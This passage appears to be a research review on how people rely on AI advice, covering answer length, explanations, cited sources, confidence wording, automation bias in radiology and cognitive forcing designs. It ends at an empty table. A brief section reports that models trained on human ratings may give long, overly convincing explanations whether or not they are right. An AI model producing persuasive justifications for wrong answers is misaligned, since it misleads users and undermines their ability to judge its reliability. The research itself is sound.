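Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether longer answers from language models are more accurate. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that research legal questions, found that models with longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The paper attributes this to the models' ability, not to length itself. GPT-5.5 had the second-best result with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most, at about 2,320. Experts' reference answers averaged 536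 words. Much of the models' extra text was headings, general background and undisputed points.

A single model's longer responses are often less accurate than its shorter ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong responses were longer than right ones in all four combinations of model and question set that it compared. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and right ones fewer than 3,000. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern for nearly all the models it tested, and *MolecularIQ* (2026) found it in the ten best models on a set of chemistry problems. This is probably because models write more on hard problems and also make more errors on them. These counts include step-by-step reasoning, so the pattern may not hold for the short explanations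 that users usually read.

Longer answers can be more accurate when a user compares different chatbots, but less accurate when she compares answers from the same chatbot. Suppose a strong chatbot writes about 1,000 words when it is right and 1,200 when it is wrong, while a weak one writes 300 and 400. Choosing the longer answer would always lead her to the stronger chatbot, which is more likely to be right, but would lead her to the wrong answer if she were choosing between a right and a wrong answer from the same chatbot. A person who has learned to prefer the more detailed chatbot could therefore make mistakes by trusting its most detailed answers.

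### Explanations and cited sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI whose answers the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this and got no feedback. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

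The questions were unusually hard. In a pilot study, fewer than half of people answered each one correctly, so intuition often favoured the wrong answer. The table shows how often participants were right. Its last two columns combine the figures for AIs that are right 50 and 90 per cent of the time, assuming people would use both in the same way.

| Theta's answer came with | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Overall, AI right 50% of the time | Overall, AI right 90% of the time |
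|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that explanations increase overreliance. But participants with explanations were right slightly more often, because they also accepted more right answers. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, explanations would help more, but even with the best of the four versions, participants would be right less often than if they accepted every answer. Their main problem would then be rejecting too many right answers.

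The explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without sources, participants rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. In both cases, the researchers had asked ChatGPT why the given answer was correct, and it produced equally convincing reasons. When the explanations came with sources, the ratings were 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones.

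Sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and participants opened at least one source only about a quarter of the time when they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who had opened a source were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but did not open them. Those who opened sources also took about a minute longer per question. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

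Some participants wrote that the presence of links made answers more credible. Readers who notice links without opening them are relying on a cue rather than checking the answer. In this experiment, every source was real and relevant, and most of the information in the sources seemed accurate. Kim and colleagues cite other research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources did not support. Users who trust an answer because it has links would do worse with such a system, and they would not notice unless they opened the links.

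People are more willing to look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to assess eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen; 64 per cent opened both for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants relied on the AI's verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong.

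These rates are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' results. Warren and colleagues' participants could choose to "do more research" without penalty if they did not want to use the AI's verdict, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer yes or no. Warren and colleagues also designed the task to last up to five minutes per claim and told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might open far fewer documents.

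Even people who read the evidence used cues to judge it. The researchers had removed the publishers' names, so some participants judged its quality by its format and language. One wrote that "actual numbers and data from respectable sources" usually persuaded them to side with the AI, although nothing on the screen showed whether the sources were respectable. Numbers can be a helpful cue if they make a claim easier to check, but false claims can contain as many numbers as true ones.

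### Contradictions as a warning

A contradiction in an explanation can suggest that the answer is wrong. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Kim and colleagues found such contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. In their material, an answer was therefore always wrong when its explanation contained a contradiction, but three quarters of the explanations for wrong answers contained none.

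Participants accepted 83.3 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it contained a contradiction. The contradictions seem to have helped participants reject wrong answers, though they appeared in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Most people still gave the wrong answer when the explanation contained the figures that disproved it.

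In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that readers often miss contradictions in AI answers. They showed 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions with answers from GPT-5. In seven answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so readers could catch the error by following the steps. Participants spotted an estimated 25 per cent of these errors in short answers, 54 per cent in medium ones and 31 per cent in long ones.

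The evidence is too weak to conclude that medium-length answers are best. The estimate for medium answers is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 36 to 71 per cent. Each question had only one answer, so each of the three lengths had only two or three of the seven errors, and those in the medium answers may have been easier to spot. Even the longest answer had only 150 words, far fewer than the legal answers from current models.

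### Explanations without content

People who trust an answer because it has an explanation might trust it even when the explanation contains nothing useful. For example, the explanation for recommending a loan's approval might be only that the application meets the system's criteria for approval. Eiband and colleagues studied such empty explanations in 2019, and Kim and colleagues cite several experiments in which flawed or meaningless explanations increased people's trust and reliance.

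More recent experiments suggest that people do notice when an explanation is empty. Warren and colleagues gave one group a text that only repeated the AI's verdict and certainty. A second group read why the AI had reached its verdict, and a third read what made it more or less certain. The first group complained about the lack of information and rated their text less helpful than the other groups rated theirs. They also opened all of the evidence more often, 83 per cent of the time compared with 55 to 57 per cent in the other groups.

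All three groups relied on the AI's verdict about equally often. This is evidence against the idea that a fuller explanation always makes people trust the AI more, at least when the evidence is easy to read. But every group saw some text, so the experiment did not test whether an empty explanation increases reliance compared with no text. The maze experiments did include a group without explanations, and written directions did not increase overreliance in those experiments.

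The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that any explanation will persuade people. A short sentence that adds nothing is easy to recognise, but the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were harder to see through because they gave specific facts and figures that appeared to support the wrong answer.

### The feeling of having understood

An explanation can also make people think they understand a system better than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, a person may feel that she knows how a zip works until someone asks her to describe how the teeth lock together. Chromik and colleagues studied this illusion in users of AI explanations in 2021.

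Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, summarise studies of explanations that list how much each feature contributed to a prediction. These explanations made people more confident in their understanding but did not improve it. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest that such lists look rigorous and so lead people to stop examining the system too early. They are arguing for a different method, which explains a prediction by comparing the case with typical examples, and they report no experiment of their own.

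A bank could test for this illusion of understanding by asking its loan officers how well they understand the system, then having them predict its recommendations for ten new applicants. If officers who have read the explanations feel more knowledgeable than those who haven't but predict no better, the explanations have increased only their confidence. That confidence is harmless if an officer has no further use for the knowledge, but harmful if it stops her from asking a question that would have revealed an error.

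Kim and colleagues' results suggest that explanations discourage questions. When Theta was wrong and gave neither an explanation nor sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3 per cent of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 27.6 per cent. The fall was almost the same when Theta was right, so people were no more likely to keep asking when its answer was wrong.

A fluent explanation may also give people a false idea of how the AI reached its answer. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses explained, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers, while three who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached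 its decision. This matters to an auditor who suspects a credit model of penalising applicants for their postcodes, because the auditor needs to know how the model made its decisions. It may not matter for a trivia question, since a good argument for the answer is useful wherever it came from.

### Who can restore a broken cue

Users could in principle learn that length is a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy. A user would need to learn which answer was right in about 60 pairs of different lengths to tell a cue with a validity of 0.7 from a worthless one, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. But most people seldom ask for two answers and may never learn which was right. If a new model behaves differently, they would have to start again.

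An organisation can do this more easily than a single user. The bank could collect 60 pairs from its own records, measure the validity of length, and tell all its staff the result. This would stop them from relying on a worthless cue but would not give them a better one.

Developers can do more because they have access to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that people's trust in an answer depended strongly on how certain it sounded. They trusted answers least when the model wrote "I am not sure", more when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and most when it wrote "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to its internal confidence, by keeping only the participants' estimates for answers where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65 per cent, "somewhat sure" when it was between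 65 and 75 per cent, and "sure" when it was higher.

With matched wording, participants' discrimination rose from 0.589 to 0.694 for GPT-3.5, from 0.602 to 0.652 for PaLM2 and from 0.593 to 0.689 for GPT-4o mini. This closed about one to two thirds of the gap between participants and the models. Calibration also improved for all three models. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data, which inflates these figures, but for GPT-3.5 the average result across all the thresholds they tried was still better than with the default explanations.

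Participants did not become more accurate in their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. An accurate "I am not sure" from a model is therefore most useful to someone who can look the answer up, ask an expert or put off the decision.

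Developers also have to choose a measure of confidence that users will understand. Warren and colleagues' fact-checker judged one claim to be false with 31 per cent certainty. The figure came from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model had divided its probability between "true" and "false". A reader could mistake it for the probability that the verdict was right, and conclude that the claim was more likely to be true.

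Participants relied on the fact-checker 62.6 per cent of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5 per cent when it was low. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty was as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones, which meant that certainty could not help participants tell them apart. Relying more on high-certainty verdicts would help people if the system's certainty reflected its accuracy.

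Developers may also have helped make length and fluency less reliable signs of a correct answer. Many train language models on human ratings, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this encourages long, overly convincing explanations because raters tend to prefer them. If so, developers have built models that give detailed explanations whether or not the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that once a model has produced an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer.

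A developer competing for high ratings may have little reason to make its model admit doubt more often, but customers can test whether the model is right more often when it sounds sure. The bank could collect a few hundred of the system's statements about past applicants, group them by how sure they sounded, and compare how often each group was right. If statements beginning with "I am sure" were right no more often than the rest, the bank should tell its officers to ignore the phrase or ask the developer to remove it.

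## Moving one's own judgement towards the AI's

People often revise their opinion after they see an AI's answer. Suppose the loan officer values a house at $300,000, sees that the bank's system values it at $340,000, and settles on $332,000, most of the way to the system's figure. A researcher might call this anchoring or automation bias, but it could also be a sensible response to a better-informed adviser.

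### Three explanations for the same shift

The officer may have learned from a good adviser. If the system's valuations have usually been closer to the sale price than hers, its figure is evidence of what this house is worth, and she should use it.

Anchoring, in which a person stays too close to the first number she considers, can pull the officer towards either the system's estimate or her own. If she sees the system's figure before thinking about the house, she may adjust too little from it. If she makes her own estimate first, she may give too little weight to the system's.

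With automation bias, a person relies on the system's figure instead of searching for information herself. She might skip the surveyor's report because the screen already shows a valuation. In Chen and colleagues' model, a perfectly rational person also searches less after good advice, so searching less shows automation bias only if she searches less than the quality of the advice justifies.

Experiments do not always separate anchoring from other reasons for following an AI. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested whether extra time helps people move away from an AI's prediction. The researchers tried to induce anchoring by telling participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. They chose practice cases that confirmed this figure, although the AI's accuracy on the full test set was only 66.5 per cent. Participants who followed the AI too often may have been anchored, but they also had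 false information about its accuracy.

### How far a person should move

Researchers often measure such shifts by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The officer's weight is (332 − 300) ÷ (340 − 300) = 0.8. This measure suits numerical estimates, which Guo and colleagues' framework does not handle well.

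The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. Let σh be the standard deviation of the person's errors and σa that of the AI's. Assume that neither tends to estimate too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. If the person gives the AI's estimate a weight of w, then

expected squared error = (1 − w)² σh² + w² σa²

This is smallest when

w = σh² ÷ (σh² + σa²)

If σh is $20,000 and σa is $10,000, the best weight is 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8, which is what the officer used. Her final valuations then have a standard error of about $8,900, lower than either hers or the system's alone. Weighting the two figures equally would give an error of about $11,200, more than if she had just accepted the system's figure.

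If σa is $40,000 instead, the best weight is 400 ÷ (400 + 1,600) = 0.2. An officer who still used a weight of 0.8 would have an error of about $32,200, compared with $20,000 if she had ignored the system. The same $32,000 shift is ideal with one system and harmful with another, so the size of the shift alone is not evidence of bias. The bank has to compare the weight its officers use with how accurate they and the system have been on past sales.

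Different ways of using advice can also produce the same average weight. An officer who adopts the system's figure for half of the houses and ignores it for the rest has an average weight of 0.5, as does one who always moves halfway to the system's figure. When the advice is close to the initial estimate, small changes in the estimate can produce extreme weights. Someone who moves from $300,000 to $303,000 after seeing advice of $301,000 has a weight of 3.

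### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The officer and the system may both rely on sales records from before a flood, in which case both will value the house too highly. Averaging cannot remove an error that they share. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (σh² − ρσhσa) ÷ (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

The table gives this weight for an officer whose errors have a standard deviation of $20,000.

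| Standard deviation of the AI's errors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| $20,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $40,000 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0 |

When the officer and a system tend to make the same errors, she should give more weight to whichever of them is more accurate than she would if their errors were independent, because the other adds less new information. With a correlation of 0.5, she should adopt the better system's figure unchanged and ignore the worse system's. If she and the system are equally accurate, she should still average their figures, but this reduces her error from $20,000 only to about $17,300, compared with about $14,100 when the errors are independent.

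Shared errors also make agreement with an AI less reassuring. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) gives the example of heart disease, which doctors have historically underdiagnosed in women. A model trained on their records may repeat the mistake. A doctor who sees no sign of heart disease and finds that the model agrees will feel more certain, although both may have learned from the same flawed diagnoses. The weight of advice cannot reveal this problem, because there is no shift to measure when the two estimates are equal. Von Felten argues that researchers should study human and AI biases together, since they can amplify or offset each other.

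### What the order of information can reveal

To use the weight of advice as evidence of bias, a researcher must know how accurate the person and the AI are. Testing whether the order of information affects judgement avoids this difficulty. Two groups receive the same information in different orders. If the order itself is uninformative, both groups should reach the same conclusion on average. If they don't, at least one group has judged wrongly, regardless of the best weight.

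*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies, some of which varied whether people saw the AI's advice before or after forming their own view. Agudo and colleagues asked participants to assess a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues found the same effect among doctors who read heart traces and scans, but seeing the AI's advice first also made their diagnoses more accurate. Proof that people anchor on advice they see first is therefore not enough to decide which order a hospital should use.

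The order in which people discover a system's strengths and weaknesses can also matter. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, asked students to check whether kitchen staff had followed certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could search 30 cooking videos with an AI tool that recognised actions and objects. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Some students started with the first set of rules and others with the second, and about half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's results. The analysis covered 110 students.

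Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first. But the students who saw the weaknesses first later underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and were less confident in these estimates. The two groups did not differ clearly in their estimates of its weaknesses. The effects were modest, with order accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in mistakes.

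Explanations did not remove the effect of order. They made students more confident when predicting the tool's results, but students predicted correctly about 60 per cent of the time with or without them. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

The difference in mistakes is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Students had good reason to trust the tool on the next rule if they had just watched it succeed on four, and good reason not to if they had watched it fail. The two groups had received the same rules only by the end, so their later estimates make a fairer comparison. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the students chose their own searches and may have seen different results.

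Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, controlled what people saw more tightly and found much smaller effects. Across two experiments, 713 participants saw blurred photographs in which a box marked where a fictional AI had located a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the AI was right on 60 per cent of the 40 images overall. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent halfway through for one group, fell from 80 to 40 per cent for another, and stayed constant for a third.

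The order of the AI's errors mattered mainly for hard images on which the AI had misplaced its box. On these images, participants' final boxes overlapped the AI's by an average of 19 per cent in the group that saw most of its errors early, and by 24 per cent in the other two groups. The groups reported almost the same trust in the AI. In the second experiment, participants completed one session with an AI of high, medium or low accuracy, then heard that the researchers had updated it. In the next session, all groups saw the same images, and their agreement with the AI did not depend on how accurate it had been before. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update.

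One likely reason for the smaller effects is that participants could check each box by looking at the photograph, whereas the students had to search through videos. First impressions probably matter most when the AI's output is slow to check.

### What researchers count as automation bias

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total, and 11 of the studies were about health care. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. They conclude that trust and task complexity contribute most to automation bias, and that professional experience protects best against it, although experts are not immune.

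The studies most often measured automation bias by how often people agreed with wrong recommendations, a measure that Guo and colleagues criticise. For example, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted any response that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

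Three studies in the review found no automation bias. In one of them, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed a low algorithmic score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, which means they used the algorithm selectively, when it supported a stereotype. Romeo and Conti reply that such studies miss people who express doubts about an AI and follow its wrong advice anyway.

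It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the advice coming from an AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it was labelled as an AI's or a human expert's. But Romeo and Conti report a study of financial cooperation in which people relied more on advice labelled as AI, even when it contradicted other information they had. If doctors defer equally to wrong advice from colleagues, a hospital that warns them only about AI leaves part of the problem unaddressed.

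### Twenty-seven radiologists and twelve wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 means uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

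The table shows how often readers chose the right category. The last column combines the other two for the 40 later mammograms, assuming the percentages refer to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions for those mammograms.

| Readers' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
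| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

More experienced readers were about as accurate as less experienced ones when the AI's suggestion was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong. Even so, the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70 per cent. The inexperienced and moderately experienced readers did worse, partly because they also chose the wrong category for about one in five mammograms where the suggestion was right. Telling them to trust the system less might have increased these errors. In Guo and colleagues' terms, they probably had a discrimination loss, but calculating it would require their unaided judgements.

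Without those judgements, we also cannot tell how many of the errors the suggestions caused. The figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to judge. If very experienced readers would have judged 60 per cent of those 12 correctly on their own, the suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points; if 80 per cent, by about 35 points.

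*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, compared how nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent, and among very experienced ones it stayed at 63.3 per cent. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the results support the view that experience protects people from being misled by false alarms.

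Experience may protect less against false reassurance than against false alarms. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced readers were more likely than more experienced ones to follow suggestions that were too high. But according to Romeo and Conti, errors of omission were about equally common at all levels of experience.

### From planted errors to clinical use

Planted errors show that people can be misled, but not how often this happens at work. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than expected from a system in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The first ten suggestions were also right, which gave the readers good reason to expect more accuracy than the system went on to deliver.

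How often the AI errs affects whether people make more mistakes by following bad advice or by failing to use good advice. Suppose the system erred on only 5 per cent of mammograms and inexperienced readers responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment. They would choose the wrong category after a wrong suggestion in 4 per cent of all their readings and after a right suggestion in 19 per cent, so their main problem would be failing to use good advice.

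Real errors may also occur on different images from planted ones. A real system is likely to miss faint or unusual tumours, which radiologists also find difficult. The radiologist would then have missed some of these cancers even without the AI, so the AI does less harm than an experiment with planted errors suggests. But she is also less likely to catch the AI's mistakes, because these tumours are hard for her to spot too.

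The best evidence from practice is the MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and the AI cut their reading work by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76, and the proportion of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

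These results show that the benefits of the AI outweighed whatever harm its errors did, but not that the radiologists resisted wrong advice. A smaller study in Sánchez's review gives an idea of that harm. Ten readers from the British screening service assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it.

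Both findings can be true. If the AI misses one cancer in ten and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, they detect about 3 fewer cancers per 100. A 4-point rise in their sensitivity on the other cancers makes up for this. If the AI misses half of all cancers, the rise has to be 32 points. The ten readers worked with a test set that contained unusually many AI errors, so their results are weak evidence of whether the AI helps or harms detection overall in a clinic.

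Evidence from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, is similarly mixed. In a trial with 685 patients, AI support raised the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But after four Polish centres introduced such a system, their doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors may have come to rely on the system's prompts to direct their attention. However, the study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after it, so differences between the patients could also explain the fall.

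Doctors sometimes move too little towards the AI's judgement. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that physicians may have anchored on their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test this. The trial used an old model and only six cases.

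### When a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall

Accuracy figures like those from the mammography experiment count every wrong category equally. But in screening, a missed cancer can be fatal, while a needless recall means worry and further tests for a healthy woman.

Suppose that missing a cancer is 50 times as costly as a needless recall, and let p be the probability that a woman has cancer. Recalling her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and sending her home has an expected cost of p × 50. Recall is the better choice when

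50p > 1 − p, or p > 1/51

The threshold is about 2 per cent. Among women just above it, about 49 in 50 recalls are needless, but recalling them is still right.

The threshold for recall depends heavily on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall. It would be about 9 per cent if a missed cancer were only 10 times as bad, and 0.5 per cent if it were 200 times as bad. In MASAI, about 8 women in 1,000 (0.8 per cent) had a cancer that appeared at screening or before the next round, so a ratio of 200 would mean recalling a woman of average risk without looking at her mammogram.

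A radiologist can therefore be right to lean towards the AI's alarms. Suppose she puts a woman's risk of cancer at 0.5 per cent, and the AI flags the mammogram. The AI flags 80 per cent of cancers and 5 per cent of healthy women. If its errors are independent of hers, the flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05), which raises the probability to about 7 per cent. She should recall the woman. If she recalls 100 such women, about 93 will be healthy. A researcher who counted accepted errors would record 93 cases of overreliance, although finding the 7 cancers is worth 350 needless recalls.

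By this standard, the inexperienced readers who followed suggestions that were too high may have been partly right to do so. A reader who cannot rule out cancer has good reason to choose the more cautious category. Whether that choice was sensible depends on how likely cancer was and whether the higher category changed the patient's care. Scoring readers only on whether they chose the correct category leaves out both factors.

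Test sets with many cancers make such judgements harder to interpret. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied radiologists reading a set in which half the women had cancer. Suppose a reader sees a shadow that is twice as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. In that set, a woman with the shadow has a 67 per cent chance of having cancer. Where 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, her chance is 1.6 per cent, just below the threshold for recall. A reader who rightly recalls her in the test would be slightly too cautious doing the same in the clinic.

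Moving towards the AI's judgement is more dangerous when the AI calls a mammogram normal. Suppose the radiologist puts the risk of cancer at 6 per cent because of a faint shadow, and the AI does not flag the mammogram. If the AI finds 80 per cent of cancers that look this faint, the missing flag lowers the probability to about 1.3 per cent, and the radiologist can send the woman home. If it finds only 40 per cent, the probability is still about 3.9 per cent, and the radiologist should recall her. The radiologist therefore needs to know how well the AI detects the kind of cancer she suspects, rather than its overall accuracy.

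With some warning systems, the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that a patient is safe. Sánchez cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gave an alert for 33 per cent of patients with sepsis and 17 per cent of those without it. If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 10 per cent and no alert appears, she should lower her estimate only to about 8 per cent. She is unlikely to learn how weak this evidence is from her own patients, because she sees them one at a time and most of those without an alert never develop sepsis.

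## Forcing people to think before they accept AI advice

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, so a hospital may do better to change its software. Cognitive forcing makes a doctor think about the patient before she can act on the system's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through checklists, pause before diagnosing, or explicitly rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that such measures improve diagnoses more than teaching doctors about biases does, then tests whether forcing also stops people from accepting wrong AI advice.

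### An experiment with photographs of meals

The 199 participants in the experiment looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would find the right ingredient 10 per cent of the time and the best complete answer 1 per cent of the time.

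A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. For example, if it overlooked the rice in a photograph of rice, carrots and chicken, it might suggest replacing the carrots. Its figures for carrots could all be correct, but anyone who compared its list with the photograph would see that the rice was missing.

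Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- Deciding first: they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- Waiting: they looked at the photograph for 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing it.
- Asking: they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

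Each participant used two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each. The table combines the three forcing designs because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. Readers can use the other rows to calculate the figures for questions the AI got right.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
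| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best complete answer, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best complete answer when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing people to think before they accepted AI advice clearly reduced overreliance when they chose the ingredient. Some overreliance remained, since people without AI found the right ingredient far more often on the same questions. For the complete answer, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

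### What forcing cost when the AI was right

Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. For every twelve questions, it prevented about 0.6 mistakes where the AI was wrong and added about 0.45 where the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues did not test the drop from 72 to 67 per cent, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the value of forcing depends on how often the AI errs. With an error rate of e, the share of right ingredients would be

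advice shown at once: 0.72 × (1 − e) + 0.08 × e

forcing: 0.67 × (1 − e) + 0.27 × e

Immediate advice and forcing lead to equally accurate answers when the AI's error rate, e, is about 21 per cent, just below the 25 per cent in the experiment. If the AI erred on only 5 per cent of meals and people used it in the same way, they would be right 69 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 65 per cent with forcing. Forcing also takes more time. For a loan officer with 200 files a month, a 30-second wait on each would add 100 minutes of work a month. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

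Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the average ratings only weakly support this. On a five-point scale, participants' wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 with immediate advice and 3.62 with the forcing designs, and their trust averaged 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was significant, although participants found the forcing designs more complex.

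The stronger evidence is that participants who answered more questions correctly when the AI was wrong also liked and trusted the system less. But they may have rated it lower because they noticed its errors, such as overlooking a plate of rice, and not because they disliked having to think.

### Who benefited

Need for cognition is a personality trait: how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants into a lower and a higher half. They were concerned that forcing people to think might mostly help those who already think hard, and so widen the gap between the two groups.

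| | Low need, advice at once | Low need, forcing | High need, advice at once | High need, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
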